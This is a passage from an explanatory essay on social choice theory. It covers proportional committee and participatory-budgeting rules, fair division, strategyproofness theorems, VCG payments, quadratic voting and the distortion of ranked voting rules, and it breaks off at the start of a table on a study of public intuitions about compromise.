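C's supporters pay 1/9 each and have about 0.16 each left. The seven who approve D then have 1.13 between them, so they can elect D. E's two supporters have only 0.55 between them, and the supporters of the other two candidates can't afford them either. The method therefore elects C and D and leaves the third seat empty, whereas PAV would give that seat to E.

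Baychkov shows that a version of PAV can also meet standards of equal power if it is allowed to leave seats empty. It subtracts n/k from the score for each seat filled, where n is the number of voters and k the number of seats. In the example, n/k is 11/3, or about 3.67. Electing C adds 9, but electing D as well would add only 7 × ½ = 3.5, so this version elects C alone. For every committee it elects, there is a set of payments that the voters could afford, even though the rule doesn't use payments to choose committees. The limit that Peters and Skowron proved doesn't apply to this rule, because its score also depends on the size of the committee.

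### What happened in city budgets

According to *Streamlining Equal Shares* (2025), hundreds of cities use participatory budgeting. Under the usual greedy voting rule, the city funds the most popular projects first and continues until the money runs out. Under Equal Shares, the city divides the budget equally among the voters, and a project's supporters pay its cost from their shares. If voters score the projects, those who give a project a higher score pay more towards it.

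The Swiss city of Aarau used Equal Shares in 2023 to choose which of 33 proposed projects to fund with 50,000 francs, as *Designing Digital Voting Systems for Citizens* (2023) reports. About 1,800 of its roughly 22,000 residents voted, using a ten-point ballot. Equal Shares funded 17 projects, while the greedy rule would have funded 7 that cost more on average. Every district got some of the money, which would not have happened under the greedy rule. This spread across districts is better evidence of proportionality than the number of projects, which isn't a benefit in itself because the budget was the same. The Polish towns of Wieliczka and Świecie have also tried the method, according to *Fair Voting Outcomes with Impact and Novelty Compromises?* (2024).

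*An Empirical Analysis of Participatory Budgeting in Amsterdam* (Nelissen, 2023) recalculated 35 of the city's budgets. Equal Shares did better than a greedy rule on every fairness measure studied, but gave slightly lower total satisfaction. This comparison assumes that people would have voted the same way under either rule.

The main practical difficulty is unspent money. On data from real elections, *Method of Equal Shares with Bounded Overspending* (2024) found that the basic method spends only 45% of the budget on average. Many voters have some money left, but no remaining project's supporters have enough between them to fund it. One remedy is to keep raising everyone's imaginary allowance a little and rerunning the method until the chosen projects would cost more than the real budget. Another is to let supporters overspend within limits.

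Equal Shares can also reject very popular projects. If a project costs half the budget and 45% of voters support it, their combined shares are too small to pay for it. *Fair Voting Outcomes with Impact and Novelty Compromises?* uses earlier election data to show that Equal Shares can drop the four most popular projects, which a city would need to explain to residents.

The benefit of a proportional rule also depends on how divided the voters are. When Fain and colleagues calculated core outcomes for votes from Stanford's participatory budgeting platform, the results matched the outcomes with the highest total satisfaction. In those elections, simple approval counts already met the core's standard of fairness. Proportional rules are more useful in a city where one district can outvote the others every year.

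### Dividing goods

A public project benefits all its supporters at once, but only one person can own a painting. Suppose Ana and Ben inherit three items, and the value of a bundle to each of them is the sum of the values of its items:

| | Painting | Bicycle | Desk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 10 | 6 | 5 |
| Ben | 4 | 3 | 3 |

The sum rule gives everything to Ana because her numbers are higher. The product rule gives her the painting and gives Ben the bicycle and the desk, for a product of 10 × 6 = 60. Ana still envies Ben a little, since his two items are worth 11 to her. But if we took either item away from him, she would prefer her painting to what was left.

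In 2016, Ioannis Caragiannis, Moulin and colleagues proved that when a division has the largest product of utilities, anyone who envies another person would stop if we removed some single item from the other person's bundle. Economists call this property envy-freeness up to one good.

To see why, suppose Ana would still envy Ben no matter which item we took from him. Among the items of his that she values, pick the one with the lowest ratio of Ben's value to Ana's, and give it to her. Let a and b be the item's values to Ana and Ben. Let A and B be the values they place on their own original bundles, and let E be the value Ana places on Ben's. Because we picked the item with the lowest ratio, b/a is at most B/E. Because Ana would still envy Ben if he lost this item, A + a is less than E. Multiplying these inequalities gives (A + a) × b/a < B, which rearranges to (A + a)(B − b) > AB. The transfer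 raises the product, so the original division did not maximize it.

The result doesn't require a common unit, since doubling all of Ben's values changes neither the choice nor anyone's envy. It does require the value of a bundle to be the sum of its items' values, so the argument fails for a pair of shoes, where each is worth little without the other. It also assumes that nobody would rather be without an item, so it doesn't cover chores. If there are fewer items than people, every division has a product of zero, so Caragiannis and colleagues first give something to as many people as possible and then maximise the product for those people. The result also assumes that everyone has an equal claim, which may be wrong if a will leaves Ana two thirds of the estate.

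## Can a rule make honest reporting pay?

So far we have mostly assumed that people report their preferences honestly, but they may do better by lying. In the nine-person example, the sum rule chooses X with a total of 56, although X is group A's last choice. If each of the four members of group A claims that W is worth 14 instead of 6, W's total rises from 29 to 61 and W wins. One member acting alone could make W win by claiming 34.

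Group B could respond by inflating its own numbers for X, and the reports would soon mean very little. A fixed scale doesn't solve the problem. When everyone scored the options honestly from 0 to 10, Y won with 52 points. If group A's members instead give W 10 and every other option 0, W wins with 40 and X comes second with 35.

The first lie fails under the product rule, because claiming 14 for W raises W's product only to 38,416, far below Y's 1,215,000. But group A can report lower numbers for the other options. If its members report 6 for W, 0.1 for X and 0.5 for Y and Z, the products are 1,296 for W, 121.5 for Y, 100 for Z and 1.6 for X, so W wins. A single member can also make W win by reporting 0 for every other option, because one zero makes a whole product zero. If a member of group B does this for X at the same time, all four products are zero and the options tie.

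A rule is strategyproof if nobody ever gains by misreporting preferences, whatever the others report. Neither the sum nor the product is strategyproof.

### The Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem

Voters can still gain by misreporting their preferences on ranked ballots. Under plurality, W wins our example with 4 votes, but both members of group C prefer X to W. If one of them votes for X instead of Z, W and X tie. The other can then make X win by doing the same.

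The philosopher Allan Gibbard in 1973 and the economist Mark Satterthwaite in 1975 independently proved that under almost every voting rule, a voter can sometimes gain by misreporting their preferences. Their theorem covers rules that pick exactly one option for any combination of voters' rankings, without using chance. If at least three options can win and the rule is strategyproof, meaning no voter can ever gain by misreporting, then it has a dictator, a voter whose favourite among those options always wins.

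One proof turns the picking rule into a ranking rule and then applies Arrow's theorem. Assume that nobody's ranking contains ties. Suppose the rule is strategyproof, and that when Ana alone changes her ballot, the winner changes from the coast to the city. Her old ballot must rank the coast above the city, or someone with those preferences would gain by submitting the new one. By the same reasoning, her new ballot must rank the city above the coast. So if changing one ballot changes the winner, the new winner must have overtaken the old one on that ballot.

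To rank two options for the group, we move both to the top of every ballot, keeping each person's order between them, and see which one the rule picks. We can check that this works:

- An option that everybody ranks first always wins. It wins on some set of ballots, and nothing overtakes it when we move it to the top of each one.
- The rule never picks a third option when the same two are at the top of every ballot. If it did, we could put one of the two first on every ballot without anything overtaking the third option. The third option would still win, although everybody now ranks another option first.
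- The group ranking meets the Pareto condition, because if everyone prefers one of the two, it is first on every ballot.
- It meets Arrow's independence condition, because rearranging the options below the top two doesn't let either of them overtake the other.
- It has no cycles. If we move three options to the top, the winner also beats each of the other two separately.

By Arrow's theorem, this ranking has a dictator. The option that wins on the original ballots also wins when we move it and any rival to the top, so it comes first in the group ranking and must be the dictator's favourite.

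Gibbard proved his version for any procedure, whether people submit rankings, scores or something else. If at least three outcomes are possible and everyone always has a ballot that is best whatever the others do, there is a dictator. Collecting utilities instead of rankings therefore doesn't avoid this result.

The theorem assumes that people may have any preferences, but if preferences are single-peaked, choosing the median voter's favourite is strategyproof. Someone whose favourite lies to the left of the median can move the result only by claiming a favourite to the right of it, which pushes the result further away. Majority rule between two options is also strategyproof.

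### Drawing a ballot at random

In 1977 Gibbard extended his result to rules that choose by lottery. He required that an honest ranking give each person the highest expected utility, whatever utilities lie behind the ranking. If there are at least three options, and the rule never gives a chance to an option when everyone prefers the same alternative to it, the rule must be a random dictatorship. It draws one person, with probabilities fixed in advance, and picks that person's favourite. Nobody has a reason to lie, since a person's ballot matters only if that person is drawn.

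If each of our nine people has an equal chance of being the dictator, W wins with probability 4/9, X with 3/9 and Z with 2/9. Y never wins, although it is everyone's second choice. The expected utilities are about 3.9 for each member of group A, 6.7 for group B and 2.2 for group C. A lottery with a 90% chance of Y and a 10% chance of X would raise these to 4.6, 7.0 and 2.9, so all nine would prefer it. Random dictatorship can therefore produce a lottery that everyone likes less than some other lottery, even though it never picks an option that everyone likes less than some other option.

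### Making people pay for their influence

Another way to encourage honest reporting is to charge people money. Suppose Ana would pay up to £70 to have the coast instead of the city, while Ben would pay up to £40 and Cleo up to £20 to have the city instead. The coast wins by £70 to £60. The Vickrey-Clarke-Groves mechanism, named after the three economists who developed it between 1961 and 1973, charges each person for the loss their presence causes the others. Without Ana, Ben and Cleo would have got the city, which is worth £60 more to them than the coast. Ana therefore pays £60 for a result worth £70 to her. Ben and Cleo pay nothing, because the coast would win without either of them.

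If Ben claims the city is worth £60 to him, it wins by £80 to £70. But he must then pay £50, which is Ana's £70 for the coast minus Cleo's £20 for the city, even though the city is worth only £40 to him.

In general, let vⱼ(x) be what person j reports for option x, and let x* be the option with the largest total. Person i pays

maxₓ Σ vⱼ(x) − Σ vⱼ(x*), with both sums taken over everyone except i.

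Person i can't affect the first term. Apart from that term, person i's net gain (their true value for x* minus the payment) is that value plus everybody else's reported values for x*. An honest report makes the rule choose the option that maximizes this total, so no lie can do better.

The payments must leave the group. If Ben and Cleo received Ana's £60, they would have a reason to exaggerate to raise it. People can also cheat together. Suppose the utilities in our nine-person example are amounts of money. If everyone reports honestly, nobody pays, because X would still win if any one person were left out. A member of group A could make W win by claiming 34 for it, but would pay 32 to gain 5. If two members each claim 39, however, W wins and neither pays, because W would still win if either one were left out. Lalley and Weyl (2018), in *Quadratic Voting*, say the mechanism is impractical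 largely because small groups can cheat in this way and because people may have to pay large, unpredictable sums.

### Roberts's theorem and the product

Kevin Roberts proved in 1979 how far payments can take us. *Social Choice with Non Quasi-linear Utilities* (2018) gives his conditions. There are at least three options, any of which can win, and people's values for them can be any numbers. The rule doesn't use chance, and people care about money in the ordinary way, so that paying £10 reduces anyone's benefit by 10. If some system of payments makes honesty everyone's best policy, the rule must choose the option x with the largest value of

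k₁v₁(x) + … + kₙvₙ(x) + C(x),

where the weights k are not negative and C(x) is a fixed bonus for each option, such as an advantage for the status quo.

This argument for the sum doesn't depend on any view about fairness, but the assumption that values can be any numbers is essential. *Roberts' Theorem with Neutrality* (2010) gives an example with two people whose values must lie between 0 and 1, in which payments make a rule truthful even though it doesn't maximise a weighted sum. According to *No truthful mechanism can be better than n approximate* (2017), some auctions of identical items also allow other truthful rules, which can outperform the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves mechanism.

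The product rule requires gains above zero, so Roberts's theorem doesn't apply to it directly. But payments can't make it truthful either, as a small example shows. Suppose Ben gains 1 from the coast and 2 from the city. If Ana gains 3 from the coast and 1 from the city, the products are 3 and 2, and the rule picks the coast. If she instead gains 10 from the coast and 6 from the city, the products are 10 and 12, and the rule picks the city.

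In the first case, Ana will report honestly only if the coast costs her at most 2 more than the city; otherwise she would pretend to be in the second case. In the second case, she will report honestly only if the coast costs her at least 4 more; otherwise she would pretend to be in the first. No prices can meet both conditions, because Ana's willingness to pay depends on the difference between her gains, whereas the product rule's choice depends on their ratio.

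### Quadratic voting

In quadratic voting, people buy votes, and v votes cost v², so one vote costs 1 and ten cost 100. Suppose the result is worth u to someone, and p is the chance that one more vote would change it. An extra vote is then worth p × u. Someone who already has v votes pays about 2v for one more, so they stop buying when 2v = p × u. If everyone faces the same p, people buy votes in proportion to how much they care, and the option with the larger total value wins.

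Our nine people would then choose X over Y by 30 to 18, the same result as with the stake-weighted votes described earlier. Each member of group B has a stake of 10, each member of group A has 4, and each member of group C has 1. If votes cost v³ instead, people would buy them in proportion to the square root of their stakes, and Y would win by 10 to 9.5. Lalley and Weyl prove that when everyone faces the same p, only a quadratic cost guarantees that the option with the larger total wins. As the cost approaches a fixed price per vote, the people who care most determine the result, and as it becomes very steep, everyone buys about one vote.

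Everyone doesn't quite face the same p, however. Lalley and Weyl (2014), in *Nash Equilibria for Quadratic Voting*, work out what self-interested voters would do under these assumptions:

- There are two options, and each voter knows only his or her own value.
- The values are independent draws from a bounded distribution that everyone knows.
- Near a tie, the outcome shifts gradually from one option to the other instead of switching all at once.

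They prove that the expected loss of welfare shrinks towards zero as the number of voters grows. The proof has to account for rare extremists. If the average voter favours one option, someone with an extreme preference for the other may find it worthwhile to buy enough votes to overturn the result alone. The chance that the electorate contains such a person is roughly inversely proportional to the number of voters.

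The quadratic cost also gives people a reason to collude. One person pays 100 for ten votes, but ten people who buy one vote each pay only 10 in total. Someone who wants ten votes can therefore pay less by recruiting friends or inventing false identities. *Fixed-budget and Multiple-issue Quadratic Voting* (2024) reports that Weyl found the system fairly robust to some forms of collusion and fraud, but a public election would tempt people to try many forms.

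If people pay with money, wealth matters too. Someone to whom a pound matters a tenth as much will buy ten times as many votes for the same stake in utility. Lalley and Weyl therefore propose giving everyone an equal stock of "voice credits" to spend across many decisions. This removes the advantage of wealth but changes what the votes measure. Suppose someone has 8 and 6 at stake on two issues, has 100 credits to spend on them, and thinks an extra vote is equally likely to matter on each. They do best to buy 8 votes on the first and 6 on the second, since 64 + 36 = 100. Someone with only 0.8 and 0.6 at stake will buy the same votes. When people have a fixed budget and nothing else to spend it on, their votes show which issues each person cares about most, but not who cares more. Like relative utilitarianism, the system then treats everyone as having the same amount at stake overall. Lalley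 and Weyl avoid this by assuming that people can always save credits for other decisions, where the value of a credit stays steady.

Trials have been encouraging but small. Lalley and Weyl report that in laboratory experiments, people's votes were roughly proportional to how much they valued the outcome, with some noise, and the results were much closer to the best possible than under one person, one vote. But they advised against using the system for high-stakes political decisions without more small experiments.

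In 2019, Democrats in the Colorado House of Representatives used a version of quadratic voting to choose between spending bills. According to Marginal Revolution's *Quadratic Voting in the Field* (2019), each member had 100 tokens, enough for 10 votes on one bill or 5 on each of four. RadicalxChange's *Quadratic Voting in Colorado* says the vote produced a clear order of priorities after weeks of inconclusive discussion. But RadicalxChange promotes the method, and a clear order doesn't show that members voted honestly or ranked the bills well. The legislature's use of the method later led to a lawsuit, and RadicalxChange's *Plural Voting in the Colorado State Legislature* concludes that public bodies need to be transparent.

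### Honest voting on a shared budget

When people only approve or disapprove of projects, honesty looks easier to achieve. The sum rule gives the whole budget to the project with the most approvals, and it is strategyproof, meaning nobody gains by lying. But it may leave some voters with no money for any project they approve. Brandl, Brandt and colleagues (2023), in *Distribution Rules Under Dichotomous Preferences*, show that with at least six voters and four projects, no rule for dividing a budget can be strategyproof, be efficient and guarantee every voter some money for projects they approve.

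A simpler proof works for rules that also treat all voters alike and all projects alike. Five people vote on four projects:

| Voter | Approves |
|---|---|
| 1 | Park |
| 2 | Park, pool |
| 3 | Park, theatre |
| 4 | Library, pool |
| 5 | Park, library |

If we swap the names of the library and the pool, we get the same five ballots, with voters 2 and 5 trading places, so the two projects must receive equal amounts. These amounts can't be zero, because voter 4 would then get nothing. So the pool gets some money, and voter 5, who doesn't approve the pool, gets less than the full benefit of the budget.

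Now suppose voter 5 claims to approve the library and the theatre. Swapping the pool and the theatre leaves this set of ballots unchanged, so those two must receive equal amounts. If they received anything, we could move the pool's money to the park and the theatre's money to the library. Judging by the ballots, this would help voter 1 and harm nobody, so an efficient rule gives the pool and the theatre nothing. The whole budget goes to the park and the library, the two projects voter 5 really wants.

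The proof that doesn't assume equal treatment is much longer and works through 386 sets of ballots, which the team found with a computer. Any two of the three properties are compatible. The sum rule is efficient and strategyproof, and the product rule is efficient and gives everyone a share. A third rule sends each person's part of the budget to whichever of their approved projects has the most support. It is strategyproof and gives everyone a share but, as we saw, is inefficient.

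Under the product rule, no lie can more than double a person's utility, as Aziz, Lederer and Vollen (2026) prove in *Approximate Strategyproofness in Approval-based Budget Division*. In our example, honest ballots give about 74% to the park and 13% each to the library and the pool, so voter 5 gets a utility of 0.87. By lying, voter 5 gets 1, which is 15% more.

Their proof uses the same inequality that was used to show that the product rule's choice is in the core. If each person's utility under any other budget is divided by their utility under the product rule's choice, the ratios add up to at most n. Aziz and colleagues show that one person's lie can reduce the product of the other people's utilities by a factor of at most e, about 2.72, so the other people's ratios add up to more than n − 2. If the liar's ratio were 2 or more, the total would exceed n, which is impossible.

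They also show that no rule can improve on this limit if it guarantees average fair shares, as the product rule does, or if it adds up another strictly concave function of people's utilities, such as the square root. Under the minimum rule, by contrast, the largest possible gain grows with the number of projects. In their experiments, someone could almost always gain by lying under the product rule, but never by much. Since people need to know how others will vote to lie usefully, many may not find it worth the trouble. These results apply to budgets that the group can divide. When the product rule must pick a single option, one person's reports of zero utility can still decide the result.

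### Does strategic voting do harm?

Strategic voting may even improve the result. *A welfarist critique of social choice theory* (Lehtinen, 2015) draws on simulations that Lehtinen published in 2007 and 2008. Under every common voting rule he had studied, strategic voting elected the option with the largest sum of utilities more often than sincere voting did.

His explanation is that options with broad support attract more strategic votes than options with passionate supporters and many opponents. People also give up a first choice more readily when their second choice is nearly as good, so strategic votes partly reflect how much people care. Our example partly fits this account. Honest plurality voting elects W, which has the lowest sum of the four options, 29. If group C switches to X, X wins with the highest sum, 56. If groups A and C switch to Y instead, Y wins with a sum of 44. But strategy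 can also lower the sum. Honest ranked-choice voting elects X, and group A can make Y win by ranking it first, which reduces the sum from 56 to 44.

The simulations require comparing utility between people, which many social choice theorists reject. Lehtinen replies that these comparisons don't favour any particular rule if we judge every rule with the same utilities. That is a fair answer when comparing rules, but different assumptions about people's utilities and beliefs could still change the results.

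Lehtinen also thinks that strategic voting undermines judging voting rules by the conditions they meet. For instance, a Condorcet method may elect a candidate who is the Condorcet winner on strategic ballots but not on people's real preferences. He argues that any condition met by some common rules but not others can fail in this way. This shows that a rule designed to meet a condition can still violate it on real preferences, but it could do so much less often than other rules.

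We also can't tell from a higher total who benefits. Strategic voting favours people who follow the polls and understand the rule, and they may not be the people with the most at stake.

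## How much welfare can a ranked ballot secure?

The sum and product rules need utilities, but most ballots contain only rankings. We can still judge a voting rule by how much of the highest possible sum or product of utilities it secures using only the rankings.

### Measuring the loss

Suppose Ana prefers the coast to the city, Ben prefers the city to the coast, and each person's two utilities add up to 1. A rule that doesn't use chance must pick one option, say the coast. But Ana may hardly care, with utilities close to ½ for both options, while Ben has 0 for the coast and 1 for the city. The sum of utilities is then about 1.5 for the city and only about 0.5 for the coast. A rule that picks the city has the same problem if Ben hardly cares and Ana cares a lot. A coin toss has an expected sum of 1 in both cases.

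In 2006 the computer scientists Ariel Procaccia and Jeffrey Rosenschein named this kind of loss "distortion". A rule's distortion is the largest attainable sum of utilities divided by the expected sum that the rule secures, in the worst case over all rankings and all utilities that fit them. A rule that always secured the largest sum would have a distortion of 1. With two options, the lowest possible distortion is 3, or 1.5 if the rule can choose at random.

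If each person's utilities didn't have to add up to 1 and could be any positive numbers, Ben's might be a million times larger than Ana's, and the ballots wouldn't show it. Ebadian, Kahng and colleagues (2022) point out in *Optimized Distortion and Proportional Fairness in Voting* that no rule could then do much better in the worst case than ignoring the ballots and drawing an option at random. Like the 0-to-1 scale of relative utilitarianism, a fixed total settles by convention how much each person counts.

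Our nine-person example shows how cautious this standard is. Y is the Condorcet winner, but nobody ranks it first. If everyone cared only about their favourite, Y would be worth nothing to anybody, so there is no limit to how badly Y might compare with another option. W is the safest single choice because all four members of group A rank it first, so each must give it at least ¼. In the worst case for W, the sum for X is 4.7 times as large. Yet if we scale each person's utilities in our original table to add up to 1, W has the lowest sum of the four options (1.79) and Y the highest (2.46).

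Drawing one of the nine ballots at random and choosing its favourite is safer than choosing W. In the worst case, everyone likes Y exactly as much as their favourite, and the sum of utilities for Y is 2.8 times the expected sum from the draw.

### More options, larger losses

With m options, at least 1/m of voters rank the plurality winner first. Each voter gets a utility of at least 1/m from their favourite, so the winner's average utility is at least 1/m². No option can average more than 1, so plurality's distortion is at most m². According to *Best of Both Distortion Worlds* (2023), no deterministic rule can improve on this by more than a constant factor, even if it uses full rankings.

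To see why, suppose the electorate is split into m − 1 equal groups. Each group ranks a different option first, and everyone ranks the remaining option, R, second. If the rule picks R, people may care only about their favourites, so that R is worth nothing to anyone. If it picks one group's favourite, that group may value all options equally, while everyone else values R as much as their own favourite and gives no value to the other options. With ten options, the sum of utilities for R is then 41 times the winner's.

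Lotteries do much better, but Craig Boutilier and colleagues proved in 2015 that their distortion must still grow at least in proportion to √m. Suppose there are 100 options and ten equal groups, each with a different favourite. Any lottery gives at least one of these favourites no more than a 10% chance of winning. Its supporters may value it at 1 and everything else at 0, while everyone else values all 100 options equally, at 0.01 each. That option has an average utility of 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.109, but the lottery's expected average utility is at most 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.019, so the ratio is at least 5.7.

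Ebadian, Kahng and colleagues found a rule that matches this rate of growth. It relies on a 2020 result about committees of √m options. We can always draw such a committee at random so that, for any option b, fewer than 1/√m of the voters, on average, prefer b to every member. The rule then works as follows:

1. It tosses a fair coin.
2. On heads, it draws a committee and picks one of its members at random.
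3. On tails, it picks at random from all m options.

On heads, most voters have at least a 1/√m chance of getting an option they like at least as much as b. The draw on tails gives every voter an expected utility of at least 1/m, which makes up for the few who prefer b to every member of the committee. The distortion is therefore at most 2√m, or 20 with 100 options.

Elections often have only a few candidates, and in those cases the constant factors matter more than the rate of growth. Ebadian, Latifian and colleagues (2026), in *Computational Aspects of Distortion*, calculated values for scoring rules, which give each option points according to its rank on each ballot. A deterministic scoring rule picks the option with the most points, and a randomised one picks each option with probability proportional to its points.

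| Number of options | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best deterministic scoring rule found | 3 | 5.5 | 8.33 | 11.42 |
| Favourite on a randomly drawn ballot | 1.52 | 2.16 | 3 | 4 |
| Best randomised scoring rule | 1.5 | 1.87 | 2.19 | 2.47 |
| No randomised rule can beat | 1.5 | 1.83 | 2.09 | 2.30 |

The randomised scoring rules are also strategyproof, so we lose very little guaranteed welfare by insisting that no voter can gain from a dishonest ballot. But the worst cases behind these figures are extreme. Ebadian, Latifian and colleagues prove that there is always a worst case in which each voter values a few top options equally and everything else at zero.

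Asking voters for a little more than a ranking would reduce the loss. Georgios Amanatidis and colleagues showed in 2021 that if each voter also reports utilities for a number of options proportional to (log m)², distortion need not grow with m.

### Why the product loses less

For the product, we compare geometric means, the nth roots of the products for n people, so that the ratio doesn't grow because more people vote. Ebadian, Kahng and colleagues prove that the best lottery has a distortion of order log m. Their result doesn't require each person's utilities to add up to 1, because doubling Ben's utilities multiplies the geometric mean of every lottery by the same factor. With a million options, their rule's distortion for the product is at most 31, while no rule can get below 500 for the sum. For the minimum rule, the best possible distortion is of order m, even if each person's utilities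 add up to 1.

This advantage depends on lotteries or on a budget that the group can divide. If the group must choose a single option, that option may have no value for one person, which makes its product zero, even when another option has some value for everybody. If Ana and Ben toss a coin instead, the worst case is that one of them is indifferent and the other cares only about one option. The coin then gives them expected utilities of 1 and ½, while that option would have given them 1 each, so the distortion is √2.

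We can calculate an upper limit on the distortion of any lottery. Suppose a lottery has a probability q of picking an option Ana likes at least as much as option b. Her expected utility is then at least q times her utility for b, so switching to b could multiply it by at most 1/q. For each option b, we average 1/q over all the voters, and the largest of these averages is the upper limit. For our nine people, take a lottery with a 30% chance of W, 26% of X, and 22% each of Y and Z. For Y, q is 0.52 in group A, 0.48 in group B and 0.44 in group C, and the average of 1/q is 2.05. The largest average is 2.09, for Z, so the lottery's distortion is at most 2.09.

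So this lottery secures nearly half of the best possible geometric mean, whatever the nine people's utilities are. On the utilities in our table it does much better, with a geometric mean of 4.32 compared with 4.77 for the best lottery, which mostly picks Y. But we need to know the utilities to find that lottery.

The loss still grows with the number of options, m, because a ranking doesn't show how far down the list a voter's approval goes. Suppose each of eight voters has a different favourite, pairs share a second choice, groups of four share a third, and all eight share a fourth. If voters like only their favourites, the lottery should spread its probability over those eight options. If they like their top four equally, it should pick the fourth choice they all share. A rule based only on rankings has to divide its probability among the four levels of choice, and in larger versions of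 this example the number of levels grows with the logarithm of m.

The choice with the largest sum of utilities may be the one that a small group wants strongly, and ranked ballots don't show how strongly people want something. The product favours giving everyone a reasonable share, and a rule can go some way towards that using rankings alone. But requiring the rule to be strategyproof weakens the guarantee more for the product than for the sum, because the largest average of 1/q then grows at least in proportion to √m.

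### Voters and options in one space

Much better guarantees for the sum are possible if we assume that voters and options are points in a common space, and measure how bad an option is for a voter by the distance between them. The aim is then to minimize the total distance from the voters to the chosen option, and distortion is the total for the rule's choice divided by the smallest possible total.

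Suppose at least half of the voters prefer P to Q, and the two options are a distance D apart. Voters who prefer P are no farther from P than from Q, so each is at least D/2 from Q. The average distance to Q, over all voters, is therefore at least D/4. Each of the other voters is at most D farther from P than from Q, so the average distance to P exceeds the average distance to Q by at most D/2, which is at most twice the average distance to Q. The average distance to P is therefore at most three times the average distance to Q.

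A Condorcet winner therefore never has a distortion above 3. For our nine people, Y had no guarantee before and now has a good one, only because we changed our assumption about utilities.

The example of Ana and Ben shows that no rule without chance can guarantee a distortion below 3. If Ana is at the coast and Ben is halfway between the coast and the city, their total distance to the city is three times their total distance to the coast. The reverse holds if Ben is at the city and Ana is halfway. A coin toss has a distortion of 2.

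Majority cycles make it harder to reach 3. Elliot Anshelevich and colleagues, who introduced this approach in 2015, could guarantee only 5. Vasilis Gkatzelis, Daniel Halpern and Nisarg Shah proved in 2020 that 3 can always be guaranteed. Plurality Veto, a later, simple rule by Fatih Kızılkaya and David Kempe, also achieves 3. Each option starts with one point for each voter who ranks it first. Voters then take turns removing a point from the option they like least among those that still have points, and the last option to lose its points wins. In our example, W starts with 4, X with 3 and Z with 2. Groups B and C remove all of W's points, group A removes all of X's, and Z wins whatever order the voters go in.

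The best possible distortion for lotteries is still unknown. Drawing a ballot at random gives 3, and a more complicated rule reached 2.753 in 2024. In 2026, two researchers working independently reached 2.5, and *Improving Randomized Metric Distortion to 2.1441* (Shah, 2026) then lowered the figure again. The best upper bound is now 2.1248, from *Stable Voting Rules on the Edge of Optimal Metric Distortion* (Cai, Frank and colleagues, 2026), and no rule can get below about 2.1126. Shah obtained his proofs with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and checked them himself. Cai and colleagues credit the main ideas of their analysis to that model and to GPT-6 Astra.

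This rule belongs to a family that extends maximal lotteries. A simpler rule in the family chooses a lottery such that, if we draw two options from it, on average at most a third of the voters prefer any given challenger to both. Drawing the winner from this lottery gives a distortion of 7/3.

As Shah notes, a common space puts everyone's costs on the same scale, which requires the comparison between people that Robbins thought science could not supply. It also limits how much people's stakes can differ, since nobody can lose more than D when the group picks P instead of Q. That limit is plausible when a town is placing a clinic and residents care about the distance to it, but less so when some people's livelihoods depend on a decision that others barely notice. Cai and colleagues reply that the rule must do well in every space that fits the rankings, so it doesn't rely on any particular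 one. But the guarantee still requires that distances in some space describe people's costs.

### Doing well on average

A rule that protects against extreme cases may do worse in ordinary ones, as W's low sum suggests. *Optimal Voting* (Armstrong and Mattei, 2026) instead studies which rule does best on average when voters' utilities are random. It covers the whole power-mean family, including the sum (p = 1) and the product (p = 0). For every finite p, a deterministic scoring rule is optimal as the electorate grows.

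To maximise the expected sum of utilities, each rank gets points equal to the average utility of an option at that rank. If all we know is that a voter ranks an option second, the average utility of second choices is our best estimate of its utility to that voter. Adding these estimates across voters gives the option's expected sum. Boutilier and colleagues had already shown that this method is optimal for an electorate of any size. For the product, the points are the average logarithm of utility at each rank, because maximising a product is the same as maximising a sum of logarithms.

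Suppose there are four options and each utility is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. Shifting or stretching a set of points doesn't change the winner, so we can set the points for last place to 0.

| Rank | Average utility | Points for the sum | Average logarithm | Points for the product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 4/5 | 3 | −1/4 | 11/6 |
| Second | 3/5 | 2 | −7/12 | 3/2 |
| Third | 2/5 | 1 | −13/12 | 1 |
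| Fourth | 1/5 | 0 | −25/12 | 0 |

The sum gives the Borda count. Under the product's points, an option loses three times as much by falling from third place to last as by falling from first to second. Suppose six of ten voters rank P first and four rank it last, while five rank Q second and five rank it third. P beats Q by 18 to 15 under Borda, but Q beats P by 12.5 to 11 under the product's points. Y wins among our nine people under both rules, but X and W swap the bottom two places because more people rank W last.

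If utilities can't come too close to zero, lowering p brings the points towards 1, 1, 1, 0, which penalise only last places.

The case for randomisation is also weaker when rules are judged by average welfare rather than by the worst case. When voters are independent, drawing a ballot at random has the highest expected welfare of any randomised scoring rule, but in Armstrong and Mattei's simulations it gained much less over a random winner than good deterministic rules did. A committee that fears a disastrous choice has a reason to use a lottery, but one that makes many ordinary decisions may do better with a deterministic scoring rule.

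### What the averages assume

The result requires every voter to draw utilities independently from the same distribution, which must not favour any option. It also requires that there are no ties and that certain averages are finite. The uniform distribution in our example meets the last condition for the sum and the product but not for p = −1, because the average of 1/u for last choices is infinite.

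If we use the same distribution of utilities for everyone, we treat a first place as equally valuable, on average, whoever gives it. In our example, a first place is worth 16 to a member of group B and 5 to a member of group C, and points based on rank can't reflect this difference. Maskin's defence of Borda has the same limitation, since it also estimates utilities from ranks.

The assumption that no option has an advantage is just as strong. Real candidates differ in competence and popularity. If every option is equally promising for every voter, all options have nearly the same average utility in a large electorate. The expected advantage per person of using the best points then shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of voters, so choosing the theorem's best rule over another makes little difference to each person.

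Real voters aren't independent either, since people with similar incomes or neighbours often want similar things. Armstrong and Mattei tested the effect of this in simulated elections with 100 voters and 20 options. As the differences in popularity between options grew, the best points they could find moved further from the theorem's. When voters and options were given positions in a space, the best points were often very different from the theorem's. Borda came close to the best rule in one such setting, where everyone was spread evenly through a cube, but no standard rule did well in every setting.

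## Which compromise do people choose when asked?

People arguing over whether to add or multiply utilities often cite a case in which one of the rules seems to give the wrong answer, and the philosopher or economist who invented the case usually decides which answer is wrong. In *Intuitions of Compromise*, Moore, Choi and Levine (2024) instead asked members of the public about cases drawn at random from a large set in which the two rules disagree.

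### Three proposals for a health department

Participants imagined that their local health department wanted advice on three proposals. Each proposal would benefit three groups of 33 people by different amounts, and participants had to choose the "best compromise". The benefit was a shorter wait for an appointment, a shorter journey, a cheaper visit or a longer life. In the main set of cases, each group gained 1, 51 or 101 days, minutes, dollars or years. A typical choice looked like this:

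| Proposal | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
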